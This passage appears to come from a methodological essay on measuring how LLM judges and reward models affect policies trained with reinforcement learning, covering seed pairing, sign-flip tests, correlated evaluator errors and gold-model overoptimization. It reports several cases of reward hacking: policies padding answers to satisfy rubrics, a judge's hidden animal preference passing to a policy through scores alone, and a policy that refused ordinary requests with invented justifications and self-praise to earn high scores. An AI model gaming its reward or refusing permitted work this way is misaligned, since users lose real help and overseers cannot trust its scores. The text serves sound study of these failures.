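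Statisticians call this interference, and it also arises when people make the decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models people who decide some cases with the help of a prediction and others without. Seeing predictions can change how a person decides the cases without one, so the estimated benefit depends on how the researchers distribute the cases.

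In an experiment at Meta, judges in the same training run interfered with one another. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy with three reward models, which scored helpfulness, safety and the chance that a user would react with a heart emoji. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The researchers raised the weight for hearts from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, while the prompts for helpfulness and safety kept the same judges and weights. The policy's helpfulness score fell further with each increase, and its safety score fell too.

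No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned judges to prompts within a run. *LASeR* (2024) comes closest by using one reward model per batch, but a bandit algorithm picks it, favouring reward models that have produced a low training loss so far. That loss measures how clearly the policy learned the reward model's preferences, not whether the policy's answers improved.

To learn when in training a judge is useful, a team can randomize in stages. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes trials that reassign each subject at every stage of treatment. For a judge, the team could randomize the first half of each run, then copy the halfway checkpoint and randomize again for the copies. Each copy has its own weights, so its later training can't affect the others. In the Freeciv experiments, this would have separated the judge's effect late in training from the lead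 or deficit each policy already had.

#### Users

Han and colleagues also randomly assigned users to their three policies, with at least a million prompts per policy. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the policy trained with the heart judge at a weight of 0.1, and 28% more to the one at 0.3, than to the policy trained without it. About one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so with exactly a million independent messages per policy, each would receive roughly 1,000 hearts and the two gains would be about two and six standard errors.

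The policy with the highest weight therefore almost certainly earned more hearts than the one without the heart judge. It is less certain that the judge caused the whole difference, because run-to-run noise can't be measured with only one policy per weight. Hearts rose with each increase in weight, but three policies would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The answers themselves are better evidence of the judge's effect. The policies trained for hearts had a more bubbly tone, and training that pushed too hard for hearts produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", the kind of text one would expect such a judge to reward.

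When the judge only selects answers, all users talk to the same policy, so run-to-run noise is not a problem and the user is the right unit to randomize. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to reject low-scoring replies and tested this on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, although longer conversations aren't necessarily better.

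Such tests also need enough users. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), about 200 Alexa users tried each of six dialogue policies. Two policies trained with a learned reward received average ratings of 2.74 and 2.84, with margins of error of 0.21 and 0.23, so the test did not establish which was better.

### What pairing saves

Since whole runs are expensive, a team will want to learn as much as possible from each one. Pairing helps by giving two runs the same prompts, in the same order, and the same seed, so that a lucky or unlucky draw affects both. If the outcome has a standard deviation of σ across seeds in each arm, and paired runs correlate at ρ, then

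$$\text{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

In Verma's example, with a seed standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 3-point effect took 44 independent runs per arm. If paired runs correlate at 0.8, the variance of the difference between two runs falls from 50 to 10, and the required number falls to 9 pairs, or about 11 by an exact calculation. The team has to analyse the differences within pairs, because comparing the two arms as if they were independent would lose this advantage.

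*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured these correlations in an economic simulator where a government learns to set taxes, with or without a basic income for everyone. Across 22 shared seeds, the outcomes of the two systems correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but from −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the same runs as independent.

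Pairing runs by seed may help less with language models. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which kind of tax system the simulated government learns, so both runs in a pair end up with similar systems. Fine-tuning runs, by contrast, usually all start from the same weights, whether or not they are paired, and the policies' answers soon diverge even with the same random numbers. After that, paired runs mostly share just the order of the prompts. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving every source of randomness its own seed and using the same seeds for both methods in a pair.

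Pairing runs makes the estimate less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated. In Mendi and Bent's experiment on when an assistant should speak, the seed with the worst result under one reward had the best result under the other, and the correlation across the three seeds was almost exactly −1. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, but this result is a reason not to assume that it is positive.

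Test questions can also be paired. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared policies trained with an answer key, with random rewards, and with a judge that never saw the correct answers. All runs used the same prompts in the same order. The researchers then counted the MATH-500 problems that each policy had learned to solve and those it could no longer solve.

| Reward | Newly solved | Lost | Net gain |
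|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 31 | 15 | 16 |
| Answer key | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Random | 25 | 22 | 3 |

The policy trained with the judge's rewards solved 31 problems it had failed before training, compared with 25 for the policy trained with random rewards. Models solve some problems only occasionally, so many problems change between solved and unsolved by chance. Comparing the same problems before and after training removes differences in difficulty, and the random arm shows how many of these changes to expect without useful rewards. Neither comparison shows how much the net gain would vary with another training seed.

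### A preference that travels through scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 700 pairs of policies to test whether a judge's irrelevant preference can reach a policy through scores alone. The policies started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or Qwen3-1.7B and wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 0.12. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a preference for one animal by a system prompt or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list. Each policy trained on these scores with GRPO for 80 updates and never saw anything the judge wrote. Lists containing the animal's name counted as invalid and got the lowest score in their group.

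Each run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that loved a different animal. In a sloth–lemur pair, the measured trait was the margin B, the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 statements of preference that the policy had not trained on. The effect was half the difference between the two runs' changes in B:

$$S = \frac{\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}}{2}$$

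In one set of eight Llama pairs, B fell by an average of 0.595 with the sloth-loving judge and 0.772 with the lemur-loving judge. The paired runs moved together mostly for reasons unrelated to the animals. The difference in judges accounts for S = (−0.595 + 0.772)/2, or about 0.089 in favour of sloths. Without the partner runs, the sloth-loving judge would have seemed to push the policy towards lemurs.

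Kim and Choi ran 48 such experiments, which they call cells, one for each combination of two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two cells because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists. The other 46 had 8 to 28 pairs of runs each.

They tested each cell with a sign-flip test. If the judge's animal made no difference, swapping the two judges' labels would only reverse the sign of S, so each pair was equally likely to give +S or −S. Eight pairs have 256 possible combinations of signs. If all eight values of S have the same sign, only the observed combination and its exact reverse give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008.

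Testing 46 cells at the 5% level would produce about two false findings if no cell had a real effect. Kim and Choi therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. At a rate of 5%, they found an effect in 17 cells, always in the direction of the judge's preference. In six of the 17, the policy had written only numbers. An eighteenth cell passed their looser threshold of 10%. They detected no effect in the remaining 28 cells, though some may have had one.

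They added pairs beyond the first eight in 35 cells, and stopping when a result looks good can inflate an effect. But the added pairs alone also favoured the judge's direction in 27 of the 35 cells (p = 0.002), so such stopping is unlikely to explain the result.

The two runs in a pair used separate streams of random numbers for sampling, and a fixed rule decided which judge got which stream. This is a small weakness, because the sign-flip test is exact only if the streams are interchangeable. They very plausibly are, but assigning the streams by coin toss in each pair would have guaranteed it.

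The movement that paired runs shared had 1.4 to 8.5 times the standard deviation of the part due to the judge's animal. If these figures describe variation across seeds and the two parts vary independently, a ratio of k gives a correlation between paired runs of

$$\rho = \frac{k^2 - 1}{k^2 + 1}$$

or 0.32 to 0.97. Pairing would then reduce the number of runs needed by anything from a third to 97%, even though the runs in a pair didn't share a sampling stream.

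The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 corresponds to a change of about 7% in the relative probability of the two animals' names. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells, the policy's choice of animal changed in two, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

#### Removing what separates two judges

To isolate the cause, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split each score into a part c that the judges share and a part s that separates them:

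$$c = \frac{r_{\text{own}} + r_{\text{other}}}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{other}}}{2}, \qquad r = c + \alpha s$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the score from the run's own judge and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the score from the partner run's judge. If the sloth judge gives a list −30 and the lemur judge gives it −31, then c is −30.5, and s is +0.5 in the sloth run and −0.5 in the lemur run. Setting α to 1 restores each judge's original score. Setting it to 0 gives both runs the same reward, and setting it to 2 doubles the disagreement.

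They tested this in two Llama sloth–lemur cells with eight pairs per setting.

| Cell | S at α = 0 | S at α = 1 | S at α = 2 | Change from α = 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge, invented words | −0.034 | +0.073 | +0.118 | −0.107 (p = 0.023) |
| Prompted judge, numbers | +0.004 | +0.089 | +0.045 | −0.084 (p = 0.031) |

At α = 0 the effect disappeared, but the policies moved almost as far from their starting point as before and wrote as many valid lists. Shuffling the scores within each group would have been a much cruder control, because it also destroys the shared part. When Kim and Choi tried to remove the judge's information by permuting or reversing scores, the policy hardly moved (a KL divergence of 0.001, compared with 1.13 normally).

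The effect's disappearance at α = 0 is expected, because both runs then train on the same reward. The result rules out a hidden difference between the arms, such as a mistake in the code, and shows that the shared part alone is enough to teach the format and move the policy. A steady increase in S with α would have been stronger evidence, but doubling s raised the effect in one cell and lowered it in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. In the cell with numbers, the eight pairs used for comparison also had an unusually large effect. Another eight pairs with the original reward gave an S of only 0.031.

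Kim and Choi also replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks, which kept their order but changed their spacing. S hardly changed in either cell (0.060 and 0.095), so the order of the scores was enough to pass on the preference.

#### Why some preferences arrive and others don't

For a single small update, the change in the margin is approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

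where η is the learning rate, $A_i$ is the advantage of list i, and $k_i$ is how much B rises when training makes that list more likely. The two runs in a pair start from the same policy, so $k_i$ is the same for both. Let $d_i$ be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give to list i. The expected effect of the first update is then

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d_i k_i = \eta N \,\text{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k$$

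with N = 256 lists per update. This is N times a covariance, scaled by the learning rate. The judges have to disagree about lists, and the disagreement has to favour lists that move the policy in the right direction.

For example, suppose d is +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 on four lists. If k is 3, 1, −1 and −3, the products of d and k add up to 0.8 and the preference reaches the policy. If k is 3, −3, 1 and −1, the products add up to zero, so the judges' disagreement has no effect on the policy's preference, even though they disagree just as strongly.

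The formula describes the first steps well but doesn't predict individual runs. Across 35 cells, the alignment between d and k before training, averaged over several versions of each judge, correlated with the final effect at 0.49. But when Kim and Choi added up the predicted pushes over whole runs, the sign matched the outcome in only 55 of 102 pairs, which is close to chance. The values of k change as the policy changes. Recalculating the gradient at saved checkpoints gave the right sign in 59 of 60 intervals, but that calculation uses the actual weight changes. It therefore shows that the approximation is accurate for short intervals, but doesn't show that the scores predict the result.

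The same account explains why the preference did not transfer between model families. The scores from judges in the other family also reflected their preference for an animal, but those judges favoured different lists. Kim and Choi detected no effect in any of the 46 cells with such judges, and the average S fell from about 0.016 to 0.002. The Llama-based judges that trained a Tulu policy poorly may have had a similar problem. Their scores may have made useful distinctions between answers but done little to change that policy, though nobody has measured this.

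### Applying the design to quality

Kim and Choi's experiments show that researchers can isolate a small part of a judge's signal and measure its effect on a policy. The outcome they measured was a preference for an animal, so they don't show that this part improves the policy. A separate set of 12 cells, with 40 pairs each, used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six cells had a clear effect at the end of training, but in two of those the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. Those judges scored only meaningless lists, so a judge that scores real answers would have a more direct influence.

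The medical team could use the design to compare a judge that sees a rubric with the same judge without one. It would score every answer with both judges, put the scores on the same scale, and train one arm on the score with the rubric, c + s, and the other on the score without it, c − s. It would then measure the quality of the policies' answers to new medical questions instead of B. A third arm could train on c, the average of the two scores, but it would not be a control without the rubric, because c includes half of the rubric judge's score. Averaging may also cancel some of the judges' errors, so this arm could turn out best.

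The covariance would be harder to calculate in advance than in the animal experiment. Kim and Choi could compute k because B is a smooth function of the policy's weights. Clinicians' approval is not a smooth function of those weights, so the team would need a substitute, such as the log-probability of good reference answers.

#### Several judges of each type

Comparing one judge that has a rubric with one that doesn't supports a claim about only those two judges. A claim about rubrics in general requires several judges of each type, such as reward models fine-tuned with different seeds, or grading prompts with the same meaning but different wording.

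Kim and Choi's results show how much the effect can depend on which instance of a judge is used. In their elephant–tiger experiments with Llama and lists of numbers, one fine-tuned judge gave an S of −0.093 and another, built the same way with a different seed, gave +0.092. Across all six animal pairs and eight such judges, half of the 48 effects were positive and the average was close to zero. With invented words, by contrast, 40 of 42 combinations with alternative judges had a positive effect. The main experiments used a single instance of each judge for all the training, so adding more seed pairs could not have revealed this variation.

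Suppose the policies' average outcome varies between instances of the same type with a standard deviation of $\sigma_J$. With J instances per type and n pairs of runs for each matched pair of instances, the estimated effect has the variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{Jn}$$

Suppose $\sigma_J$ is 1.5 points, σ is 3 points, ρ is 0.5, and the team can run 16 pairs. If it uses one judge instance of each type with 16 seeds, the standard error is 2.25 points, and even with unlimited seeds it would stay above 2.1. If it uses eight instances of each type with two seeds each, the standard error falls to 1.06 points for the same number of policy runs, though the team has to prepare more judges.

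The analysis should then treat each matched pair of instances as one result, averaged over its seeds. A sign-flip test needs at least six such results to reach the 5% level, because five results that all point the same way give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. The team can toss a coin for each pair of runs to decide which judge gets which machine and sampling stream.

Some judges are hard to replicate in this way. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of judges that assess safety, used one commercial judge, in two versions, and one open classifier, and acknowledges that its findings about training rest on only these two judges. Outsiders can use the commercial judge only through an API, so they can't retrain it with new seeds. They can still measure how it affects their own policy, but they would have to repeat the experiment when the vendor changes the model.

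## Measuring the outcome independently of the judge

Even if the medical team assigns judges at random and trains eight policies with each one, it could draw the wrong conclusion, because the outcome evaluator may make the same mistakes as one of the judges.

Suppose the team compares its old judge with a new one that overrates answers ending in a list of safety warnings. Policies trained with the old judge add such a list to 10% of their answers, and policies trained with the new judge add it to 80%. The outcome evaluator is another language model, and it also overrates these answers, by 8 points out of 100. This shared error alone puts the new judge's policies (0.8 − 0.1) × 8 = 5.6 points ahead. If their medical content is 1 point worse, the team measures a gain of 4.6 points. The change of judge caused the higher score, even though the answers got worse. More training runs would make the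 estimate of 4.6 more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

If Y is the outcome and B is the evaluator's error, the measured score is E = Y + B, and the effect of changing the judge splits in the same way:

$$\Delta_E = \Delta_Y + \Delta_B$$

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_E$ but cannot separate its two parts. An evaluator that is equally lenient with every answer does not bias the comparison, because its error is the same in both arms and $\Delta_B$ is zero.

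### Which errors distort the result

Training moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, so the evaluator's errors matter most where they coincide with the judge's. When the drift penalty has a large weight β, the earlier formula for the best attainable policy implies that the average of any property f of the answers changes by about Cov(J, f)/β, where J is the judge's score. Let J = Y + U, where U is the judge's error. If neither U nor B is related to quality, then

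$$\text{true gain} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{\beta}, \qquad \text{measured gain} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(Y) + \text{Cov}(U, B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose Y, U and B each have a variance of 1. If U and B are uncorrelated, the evaluator measures the gain correctly, however many mistakes it makes. If their correlation is 0.5, the measured gain is one and a half times the true gain. Two equally accurate judges would train equally good policies in this model, but if only one shared the evaluator's errors, it would appear much better.

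Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6 independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

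*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Using a different type of judge may not prevent correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a commercial alternative, and found correlated errors across the two types. Some of this correlation may come from the labels, which may be wrong where human raters disagree. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the answer right appears to make the same error.

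### What an evaluator can share with the judge

| Outcome evaluator | What it shares with the judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | Everything | Any answer that the judge overrates |
| Another model from the same family | Probably many preferences | Answers that the whole family overrates |
| A model from another family, with the same rubric | The rubric | Faults that the rubric leaves out |
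| A model from another family, without the rubric | Weaknesses common to language models | Answers that fool language models in general |
| A program that checks the result | Usually nothing | Everything the program doesn't check |
| People who don't know which judge was used | Some tastes, such as a liking for confident answers | Errors that readers can't spot |
| Later real-world results | Nothing, unless the judge learned to predict them | Small effects, because much else affects the result |

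Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-OSS-20B both to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to grade the results. The model's rubric score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but it gained only 0.9 and 2.8 points on two mathematics benchmarks that compare final answers with a key. The benchmarks are too different from the rubric test to show how much of the 45.6-point gain is illusory, and the model had little room to improve on one of them because it started at 84.5%. It also gained 8 to 9 points on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but it started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Learning to answer in the expected format could explain part of that gain.

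Testing on new questions showed that the policy hadn't just memorized answers to the training questions. But as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge, this test can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, because the judge makes the same kinds of error on new questions.

#### Grading the same answers again

A simple improvement is to have a model from another family grade the saved answers, rather than new ones, so that only the grader changes. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a policy trained and evaluated using Gemini-3-Flash. A second evaluation used GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, but the researchers also generated new answers to the 81 test prompts. The trained policy scored 0.795 both times, while the untrained model's score rose to 0.772, leaving a gain of only 0.023. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the change came from the new grader.

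*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports a cleaner test. The researchers regraded the same answers with GPT-4.1 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their training method still did best on all four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method's lead didn't depend on one grader's biases, but it can't rule out that both graders overrate the same answers.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges that all used the same rubrics. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the resulting policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest (0.339), just ahead of the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.338). The ranking was similar when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the answers.

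The limit on answer length changed the results much more. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, on a subset of 1,000 prompts, the trained policy scored lower than the untrained model, 0.208 compared with 0.266, because 97% of its answers reached the limit. Depending on the limit, the same judge therefore seemed to improve the policy by 6.5 points or make it 5.8 points worse, so an evaluation should use the limit that users will have.

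#### Keeping the rubric, changing the model

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separately tested what happens when the evaluator shares the judge's rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The panelists agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

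The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, among rubric items that the weak judge had only recently begun to mark as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Some of that rise may not be exploitation, because a noisy judge always changes some verdicts by chance, and once real progress slows, chance accounts for more of the newly credited items. The widening gap between the judge's scores and the panel's is therefore better evidence of exploitation. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the judge's and panel's scores rose together.

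The policy's apparent improvement under the strong judge depended on evaluating it with the rubric. The same three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something and less than 9% to avoiding faults, so a policy could score well by writing long answers that covered every item.

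The evidence still supports the claim that the strong judge trained a better policy than the weak one, though each result comes from a single run. In science, for example, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. The evidence doesn't support the claim that training with the strong judge improved the policy. Clinicians might disagree with the panel here, since some patients benefit more from a long, complete answer than from a short one.

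#### Programs, people and later results

When a program scores a policy by running code or comparing final answers, the policy can't exploit a preference for style. But these checks cover only part of what users care about, and contamination can make a benchmark with an answer key unreliable. People can judge the rest, though they can be fooled too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

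The medical team doesn't need clinicians to grade everything. They could grade a random sample of answers from each arm without knowing which judge had trained the policy. The average difference between the evaluator's score and the clinicians' score estimates B in each arm, and subtracting one average from the other estimates $\Delta_B$. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and are independent between answers, 200 answers per arm give a standard error of

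$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20^2}{200}} = 2 \text{ points}$$

That is enough to detect the 5.6-point bias from the list of safety warnings, provided the clinicians don't also overrate such lists.

Later results, such as whether a patient had to seek further care, are harder to manipulate, but detecting a difference in them would take many randomly assigned users.

### A model in place of the truth

Few teams can afford human ratings at every checkpoint. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used 100,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train and validate smaller reward models, called proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

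The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy (β here is not the weight of the drift penalty). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With larger proxies β was smaller, so the policy could move further before it got worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

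Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The design's great advantage is that researchers can see exactly when the policy begins to exploit the proxy. But the gold score is the truth only by definition, so the design can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. They also point out that people sometimes prefer answers that only seem to do what they wanted, a problem that a gold model can't capture.

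### Judges that reason, and a gold judge that can be fooled

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* applied the gold-standard design to modern judges. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its verdicts. Some, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. Others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

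These judges trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO on prompts that were new to the judges. The gold judge scored the policies on another 1,000 prompts.

When the judge scored directly, the policies' training scores always rose, most of them to the maximum of 9, but their gold scores eventually collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A penalty on drift, which the researchers tried at four strengths with the 14B judge, didn't prevent it either. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then much faster.

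The judges' static accuracy didn't predict this difference. The table gives their agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, scores directly, with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, reasons first | 89.34 | High |
| 4B, reasons first | 85.94 | High |
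| 8B, reasons first, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.10 | Low |

The judge with the rubric had the highest agreement, but its policies failed. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, but opposite results.

The researchers then read answers from a high-scoring policy, the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all 100 answers they inspected, the model refused an ordinary request, invented a justification, and added text praising its refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even though its prompt included an instruction to watch for outputs written to obtain a high score. Rewriting the prompt to describe this particular trick didn't help.

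A benchmark with a different judge didn't expose the problem either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark used different prompts from the experiment, and its judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

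#### What still follows from the experiment

The pattern appeared with all three policies, so the higher gold scores are unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show that a reasoning judge would be better for users than the judge that used a rubric, since neither kind reliably produced a useful policy by the end of training.

The collapse of the gold scores under the other judges is more informative than their rise under the reasoning judges. When the judge's score rises while an outside evaluator's falls, the policy has very probably found errors in the judge that the evaluator doesn't make. When both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found errors that the judge and the evaluator both make.

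The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective, perhaps because the reasoning provides more detailed supervision than a score. Judges trained on that reasoning may also have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses, in which case a policy that learned to fool the judge would fool the gold judge too. The data fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could train one set of judges on the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and another on that of a model from a different family, then have both models score all the resulting policies. If each policy did best with the model whose reasoning had trained its judge, inherited weaknesses would be the better explanation. They probably don't explain the whole result, because GPT-4.1 was fooled as well.

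### Other policies, longer runs and other training methods

Even with an evaluator it can trust, the team measures a judge's effect for only one policy, one set of questions, one number of updates and one training method.

Some effects carry over well between policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited items again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from training, but that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. But both studies varied policy size within one family, and the RewardBench 2 experiments suggest that lineage can matter more than size.

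The ranking of judges can also change with the subject. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge ranked second of five on medical questions but last of five on science questions, as measured by accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

Longer runs give the policy more time to find a judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed in which researchers build known biases into a judge and record when the policy begins to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of eight such biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A comparison that ended after 60 steps would have shown no exploitation of any of them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had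 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, so the strong judge's measured advantage depends on when training stops.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that doesn't need an evaluator. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A team could use the signal to decide when to stop training with a weak judge, but not to detect a bad rubric, because it only shows how well the policy has learned the rubric.

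Changing the training method can remove an effect. Liu and colleagues combined two judges, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. When training updated all of the policy's weights, the policy trained with this combination scored 0.330 on the subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, compared with 0.296 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as a single judge. When they used LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains only a small set of added weights, both policies scored 0.295. These are single runs, so noise may have contributed, but they give no evidence that the combination helps when training with LoRA.
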